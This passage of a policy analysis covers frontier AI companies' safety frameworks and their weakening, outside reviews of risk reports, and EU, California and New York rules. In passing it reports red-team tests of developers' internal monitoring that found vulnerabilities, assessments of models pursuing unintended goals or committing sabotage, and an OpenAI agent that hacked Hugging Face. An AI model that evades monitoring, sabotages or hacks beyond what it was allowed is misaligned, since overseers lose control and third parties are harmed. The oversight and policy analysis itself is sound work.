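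Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Its main argument is that a pause by one company may achieve little or even do harm. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. As an invented example, suppose a careful developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year and two rivals have a 3 per cent chance each, for a combined chance of about 7 per cent. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the combined chance falls to about 6 per cent. But if its research and example had been restraining the rivals, and their chances rise to 4 per cent each, the combined chance rises to about 8 per cent.

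In this example, the pause makes the world safer unless each rival's risk rises by more than half a percentage point. The defence therefore depends on how much a careful developer improves its rivals' conduct by staying in the race, and Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of that. Any developer can also believe it is the careful one. Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose.

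Zvi asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Stelling and colleagues observe that when a company makes a demanding promise, it gives outsiders evidence that the promise is practical. If the company later withdraws the promise, rivals can cite that as evidence that it was impractical.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's earlier policy already included an exception. If competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that doing so would add little to the overall risk. It would then acknowledge that risk and press the US government to regulate.

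Other companies have similar clauses. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind assesses its capability thresholds relative to "widely available" models, and that Meta's threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. OpenAI's assessments of marginal risk also depend partly on other developers.

Such a clause can be reasonable for one company, because withholding help that criminals can already get from a rival's model protects few people. It becomes a problem when two companies apply it to each other. Suppose companies A and B each release models with a risk score of 10, and each allows itself to go up to 5 points above the other. Looser safeguards are cheaper and annoy fewer customers, so each company uses its full allowance.

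| Step | Company that loosens its safeguards | Its rival's risk | Its own new risk | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | B | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | A | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| 4 | B | 25 | 30 | 20 |

Neither company goes more than 5 points above the other, but B's risk has tripled. A fixed limit of 10 would have prevented the first step, as would a clause that let each company loosen its safeguards only while its risk stayed at least 5 points below its rival's. Under that clause, if A broke its own rules and jumped to 30, B could rise to 25, but A would not be allowed to go higher.

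There is no public evidence that AI companies have gone through such a spiral. A company worried about its reputation might not use its full allowance. Stelling and colleagues say only that relative standards could allow a collective weakening, and they cite the Frontier Model Forum's reply that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful developers.

Anthropic's current clauses are more specific and concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that meet its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it promises to wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic promises to wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. But if four competitors have such models and only three protect them well, neither promise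 applies. The least careful developer can therefore release Anthropic from its commitment to wait.

The policy also contains a clause that could raise standards. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily to delay a model. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. If competitors' behaviour plays a major role in its case for going ahead, both its board and its outside trust must approve the risk report, which makes that excuse harder to use, but only within the company.

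### Unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, which let the researchers compare versions. In February 2025 xAI committed itself to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and this too became something it "may" do.

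Google DeepMind made more changes between version 2.0 of its safety policy and version 3.0, which appeared in September 2025. In the table below, a "safety case" is a structured argument that a model is acceptably safe.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research | Substantially faster than in 2020–2024, with a doubling as the example | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
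| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One threshold without them |
| Safety case after release | Google DeepMind will update it | Google DeepMind may update it if monitoring suggests a need |
| Oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors | No provision | A small increase in risk relative to competitors can help to justify a release |

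Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores for these changes but didn't conclude that either had become less careful. A company can simplify its public text while improving its safety practices. Google DeepMind also tightened parts of its framework in April 2026.

The researchers mainly object that neither company published a change log with its reasons. A company might drop a numerical benchmark because the test turned out to be useless or because its next model would fail it. Without an explanation, outsiders couldn't tell which reason applied.

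Stelling and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic, which removed a more important promise but explained its reasons at length. Anthropic also keeps a change log, which is one reason its retreats are so well known. Companies that quietly revise their policies attract less criticism, which is unfair to those that keep good records.

OpenAI's history is shorter. Its first framework, labelled a beta, included a "dedicated workstream" for finding new kinds of risk and acknowledged that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues found that the later version dropped the workstream commitment. However, OpenAI kept its upper threshold for cyberattacks, even when that meant pausing some internal work on Astra.

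### Risk reports and outside review

Anthropic has expanded its commitments on disclosure while scaling back those on pausing. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report as practice for possible future obligations, together with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Four months later, version 3.0 of its policy required regular risk reports.

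METR's reviews have been substantive. METR published two versions of its March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, and two of its May 2026 review of the February risk report, because it expected Anthropic to revise the reports. In the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

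Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity commentary, notes that the company raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low" for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic also disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons. Promising to publish safeguards in detail can therefore reveal lapses that promising only to maintain them would not.

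That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

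METR described its review as relatively lightweight because it worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. But Anthropic's policy sets a higher standard for a full external review, in which reviewers may publish anything except confidential information. METR expected different terms for later work.

In November METR got much more access, and the limits were instead on what it could publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

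Other companies have followed Anthropic part of the way. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, with results published in March 2026. In October, METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with a researcher from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

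According to METR's *Updates* page, METR published a summary of its advice on OpenAI's tests of the open-weight gpt-oss models five days before its review of Anthropic's pilot report, so outside review didn't begin entirely with Anthropic. The page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by November 2026 and none of an equivalent report from another company. Other companies may have used reviewers the page doesn't cover, but the full practice of regular reports with published outside criticism doesn't seem to have spread far.

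Anthropic has also kept adjusting the rules for these reports. In April 2026 it gave its trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July it began requiring public disclosure of every redaction. But it also narrowed its promise of a fully unredacted copy from all regular staff to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

### The threshold for AI-driven research

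Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research have spread more widely than risk reports. Anthropic added one in October 2024. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and OpenAI's April 2025 framework also had one, though the texts don't show who copied whom.

Anthropic's own threshold, however, has become harder to reach. From March 2025, a model would cross the lower of the company's two thresholds if it could fully automate entry-level research. Anthropic would then have to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced both thresholds with a new one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

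Anthropic's commitments still covered the danger after the change. The company had already promised sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and version 3.0 added a category for models in a position to commit serious sabotage. But the ability to automate the work of junior researchers no longer triggered any requirement by itself.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is crossed only if the overall pace of progress increases. If progress on some index was going to slow from 10 points a year to 5, but AI kept it at 10, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, even though the pace was double what it would have been without AI. Its reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue.

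On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The revised threshold was therefore still low enough that Anthropic had to declare it met.

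### Template, competition or cost

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy arguably commits the company to less on pausing than the Seoul commitments do, which would put it below the shared minimum. If a template had acted as a ceiling, we would expect Anthropic to have come down only to that minimum. Anthropic also doesn't mention a template in its published explanation.

Other companies' practice may have mattered more to Anthropic than any text. Most of their commitments to pause were already discretionary, and Anthropic's are now closer to them. A company that sees no others bound by a strict promise may well feel foolish for keeping its own, whether or not a template exists.

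Anthropic itself emphasises competition as the explanation. Its promise to wait if it is clearly ahead is weak evidence for this. The promise implies that the company would accept the drawbacks of waiting if no rival could overtake it, but it is easy to make a promise about a situation that may never arise.

The timing is better explained by the promises becoming harder to keep. In 2023 no model was close to the higher safety levels, so strict promises about them demanded little right away. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security commitment in the month when its third safety level first applied, and it replaced its research thresholds two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out crossing one. It described the 2026 rewrite as a change to make before it reached the higher levels. It lengthened the testing interval because its staff could do only so much good testing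 in three months, a reason with no obvious connection to rivals.

Cost and competition are hard to separate, because an expensive safeguard does less commercial damage when every rival has to pay for it too. Together they fit the record better than the influence of a template does. They also help explain why Anthropic has expanded its disclosures while retreating from commitments to pause. A long risk report takes months of work but doesn't stop a release, and Anthropic redacted parts of METR's evidence that might have helped a competitor.

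## Whether law turns a template into a binding minimum

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause by publishing a new version of its policy. Legislators can make such retreats harder by prescribing what every company must do, or by requiring each company to publish a framework and penalising it for breaking that framework. The EU mostly prescribes, while California and New York mostly enforce what the companies write. A company can reduce its legal risk under the state laws by promising less, but that doesn't work where the law sets the standard.

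### The EU code of practice

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect against cyberattacks. As CSIS points out, the Act gives little detail on how to do this. The details are in a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. METR's example framework follows this code. Signing the code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

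The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which has signed only the safety and security chapter. Of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared in December 2025, seven have accepted that chapter (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The other five (G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and NVIDIA) are not on the list. Meta refused to sign because it thought the code could harm AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). IBM and Mistral, two of the Seoul signatories without a framework on METR's list, have signed the code. But the safety chapter is relevant only to companies with the most advanced models, so their signatures don't show that either has written a framework.

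A signatory with such a model must write a framework, put it into practice and keep it up to date. The framework must describe how the company will assess its models' risks and keep them acceptable. The code also sets many other requirements, such as bringing in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company can't find suitable experts. But the company must state what level of risk it finds acceptable, so METR's example leaves a space for it.

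The Commission had to wait a year before it could enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with annual sales of $10 billion, 3 per cent is $300 million. But the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, to check the safeguards of several of the world's largest companies (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

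### How "state of the art" could raise the minimum

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice". This minimum could rise without anybody rewriting it, because signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds that their safety measures will often need to be "at least the state of the art" too. If one company shows that a better safeguard works, the others may have to adopt something as good.

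How far the minimum would rise depends on what counts as state of the art. The scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks can illustrate the range, although they do not measure compliance with the code. A regulator that used typical practice as the standard would expect a score of 18 per cent, the median. Using the best single company would raise that to 34 per cent, and using the best practice on every criterion would raise it to 54 per cent. The last standard would require even Anthropic to improve a great deal. It is also the closest to the code's wording, which METR (2025) understands as requiring companies to "meet and exceed" best practice.

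A standard based on what leading companies do can stall if those companies stop improving, and it might even fall if they all drop the same safeguard. Clauses that let a company loosen its safeguards when its competitors do have the same weakness. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that neither the Act nor the code settles what makes a practice state of the art, and argues for a continuing process that involves the wider community of experts. This would help stop companies from holding the standard down, because outside researchers could show that better practices were possible.

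### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it much closer to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the RAISE Act's effective date as 1 January 2027. The table compares both laws with the EU's rules, using the number of calculations in training as the measure of a model's size.

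| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁵ calculations, or chosen by the EU's AI Office | Above 10²⁶ calculations | Above 10²⁶ calculations |
| Who must write a framework | Signatories with such a model | Developers with such a model and annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| Who receives it | The AI Office | The public | The public |
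| Time allowed for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | In force | Not yet in force |

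The higher American threshold leaves out many models. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that three models were above 10²⁶ and about fifteen were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. It concludes that California's SB 53 would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. That is probably too few, since Anthropic has also written a document to comply with the law, and companies don't always disclose how much computing power they use.

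Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a framework in New York must describe how the company sets its capability thresholds, applies safeguards before release, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights, responds to incidents and makes sure staff follow the framework. California's requirements are similar. Neither law specifies how low the thresholds or how strong the safeguards must be, and neither requires a company to use outside evaluators. Legislators in both states considered requiring them but dropped the idea, whereas Illinois included the requirement in a similar law, SB 315, in 2026.

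New York's law may become more demanding, because the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it and can write further rules. California didn't give its own agency that power, but the state still has some room to interpret its law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists the frameworks' level of detail among the choices California still has to make. That choice will determine whether a few vague paragraphs under each heading are enough.

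Both laws were weakened before they took effect. An analysis for the California Legislature records that legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and required companies to report some types of incidents only when they cause actual harm. New York cut its maximum fines by nine tenths, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

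The narrower definition of an incident soon mattered. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the hack and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered this a mistake.

### How the law can punish the stricter company

SB 53 penalises a company that fails to publish a framework, makes false statements, hides an incident or breaks its own framework (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). Penalising a company for breaking its own framework can produce odd results. Suppose two developers each promise to give outsiders a certain number of days to test a model before its release.

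| | Testing promised | Testing done | If each must keep its own promise | If everyone must test for 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 30 days | 28 days | Breaks the law | Complies |
| Developer B | 10 days | 10 days | Complies | Breaks the law |

Developer A tests its model almost three times as long as developer B, yet only A risks a fine under a law like SB 53. A can remove that risk by lowering its promise to 20 days, without testing any longer. A law that required everyone to test for 25 days would put pressure on B instead, and A would gain nothing by promising less.

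The strength of this incentive depends on the size of the fine, and California's is very small. The law covers companies with revenue of at least $500 million a year, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a company's annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, it is 0.01 per cent.

As an invented example, suppose the larger company is choosing whether to promise 30 days' testing or "appropriate" testing. It estimates a 20 per cent chance of breaking the strict promise in a given year and a 2 per cent chance of breaking the vague one. Every breach becomes public and leads to the maximum state fine, $5 million in costs for lawyers and investigations, and a loss of 0.5 per cent of the company's sales.

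| Cost | If the company breaks its promise | Expected yearly cost of the strict promise | Expected yearly cost of the vague promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $1 million | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Lawyers and investigations | $5 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Lost sales | $50 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Total | $56 million | $11.2 million | $1.12 million |

The strict promise costs about $10 million a year more than the vague one, but the fine accounts for only $180,000 of that. If this company chose the vague promise, it would mainly be protecting its reputation, which it would have had to do even without SB 53.

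The fine is also too small to make the company keep its word. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year, about $2.7 million a day. After 20 days of testing, the company would lose about $27 million by waiting the remaining ten days. It would rather pay the $1 million fine than wait, but it would wait if it expected to lose the full $56 million.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as one violation, which California's law leaves unclear, as Stelling and colleagues point out. If a company skipped a promised test and a court treated each of the next 100 days as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $100 million. A 20 per cent chance of that fine is an expected cost of $20 million, more than all the other costs in the example combined. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against precise promises until somebody settles the question, even though a fine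 of that size may be unlikely.

Enforcement is also uncertain. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) observes that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. The state has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. This makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one, because outsiders can more easily show that a company broke it. A promise that specifies 28 days is easier to check than a promise of "appropriate" testing, which a company can claim to have kept with almost any amount of testing. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, a month after SB 53 took effect, was possible because OpenAI's framework was specific enough to compare with what the company did.

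Reputation could matter more than the fine. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* mentions the loss of public goodwill alongside the penalty. Investors may also sue a company that has misdescribed its safety practices. SB 53 could make both problems worse if an official finding that a company broke its framework did more damage than a watchdog's complaint. This may be the law's main effect, and it would most affect companies that promise a lot.

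### Frameworks before and after the duties began

The new duties don't seem to have led many companies to publish their first framework. METR's count of companies with frameworks was the same in March 2025 and December 2025, four months after the EU's duties began. SB 53 hadn't taken effect by then, but most of the companies it was likely to cover already had a framework. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of the law consists of practices that major companies already claimed to follow.

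The laws have probably had more scope to raise standards among companies that hadn't published a safety framework, but it isn't clear that the laws apply to those companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' frameworks with the EU code that November. It listed documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. None of those three has signed the code, though they must still obey the AI Act if they offer a sufficiently advanced model in Europe. The American requirements would not cover a smaller model, or one from a company with too little revenue.

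There is some evidence that companies cut back their promises around the time the laws arrived, but little that the laws were the reason. xAI weakened its commitments on outside testing in August 2025, and Google DeepMind removed several specific commitments that September. Both acted before SB 53 took effect, although their lawyers may have expected it. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause in February 2026, the month after the law took effect. That timing is consistent with fear of a fine, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and it started publishing risk reports far longer than the summaries the law requires. OpenAI was still using its April 2025 thresholds in August 2026, when it paused some work on Astra.

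Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision looks more like an attempt to follow the statutory list, because it adds a vague section on governance, a subject the American laws require policies to cover. The law may have led the company to add the section without committing itself to much. But the same revision recommended stronger security, which we wouldn't expect from a company trying only to reduce its legal exposure.

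The EU code has had even less visible effect on the public documents. The Xinhua report *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the risks that the most advanced developers must address. Yet of the code's seven signatories on METR's list, only Google DeepMind had a public framework that covered manipulation in December 2025. NVIDIA, which hadn't signed the code, also covered it in its framework. The other signatories may have addressed manipulation in the unpublished frameworks they send to the AI Office.

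Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a document to meet their legal duties that is separate from their main safety policy, even though METR's November 2025 example shows that one framework can cover both the EU code and SB 53. This separation could protect strict promises, because if the law applies only to the separate document, a company can keep that document modest and promise more in its main policy without risking a fine. But then the law doesn't stop the company from weakening its main policy. New York, for instance, will require a company that materially changes its framework to publish its reasons within 30 days. That would address the complaint about xAI's and Google DeepMind's unexplained changes only if the company changed the document that the law covers.

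The laws and the companies' frameworks are similar partly because the same people helped to shape them. Marta Ziosi, for example, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, and later helped to write the guide to SB 53. The companies lobbied in both places. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the code's third draft with what leading companies already said or did, and CSIS reports that it found a great deal of overlap. CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as a "minimum common denominator". A law built from these measures can hold the leading companies to what they already do, which would be useful if they were tempted to stop, but it won't require much more of them.

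### Whether national law would limit the states

A law that sets a minimum can also stop other governments from requiring more. SB 53 already prevents California's cities from regulating frontier models, much as some states prevent their towns from requiring sprinklers. Congress could do the same to the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

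OpenAI made a similar proposal that week. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company wanted Congress to combine the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national standard and then stop states from setting their own. This would raise the minimum in the 47 states without such a law. It would lower the minimum in Illinois if Congress followed California's law and left out Illinois's requirement for outside evaluation.

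A national law could also go well beyond state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models. It too would override state laws. Under a duty of care, developer B in the testing example could no longer protect itself by promising only ten days, because it would be liable if ten days was careless, whatever its framework said.

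Override clauses matter partly because states have kept proposing AI laws after their first attempt. In late 2026, California's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). Evidently, some people in California think the state needs to do more than SB 53.

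### What companies may agree among themselves

Companies could try to agree on a floor without waiting for governments, but US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Agreeing on a shared test is relatively safe, because industries often set technical standards together. Agreeing not to release models before a certain date is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. A safety motive may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

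In September 2026, chatbot subscribers brought a case of this kind against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Saying similar things in public is not necessarily an agreement, so the subscribers may struggle to prove their case. But even a weak lawsuit could make company lawyers nervous about joint commitments to pause, and Anthropic says it can't commit to pausing alone.

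A template from an outside body carries less antitrust risk, because each company can adopt it without consulting its rivals. But it is difficult to enforce. Research on self-regulation suggests that a shared code needs penalties, and competitors who jointly punish a company for releasing a product too early would risk an antitrust suit. A regulator can impose the penalty instead. The EU has taken a step towards this with a taskforce of companies that signed its AI code of practice. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, so the companies can discuss how to apply the code with an official present.

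Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but said that guidance from regulators would be useful. Guidance might be enough for shared tests and information about dangerous models, but probably not for a joint pause, because customers could still sue.

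Companies can avoid most of these problems by asking for a law, because American courts generally allow competitors to lobby together. An international minimum would take longer. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which countries would agree on principles, including disclosing risks and incidents and having independent checks. These could become minimum duties for developers only once governments wrote them into their own laws. Burnham has indicated that the principles should come before a British AI bill.
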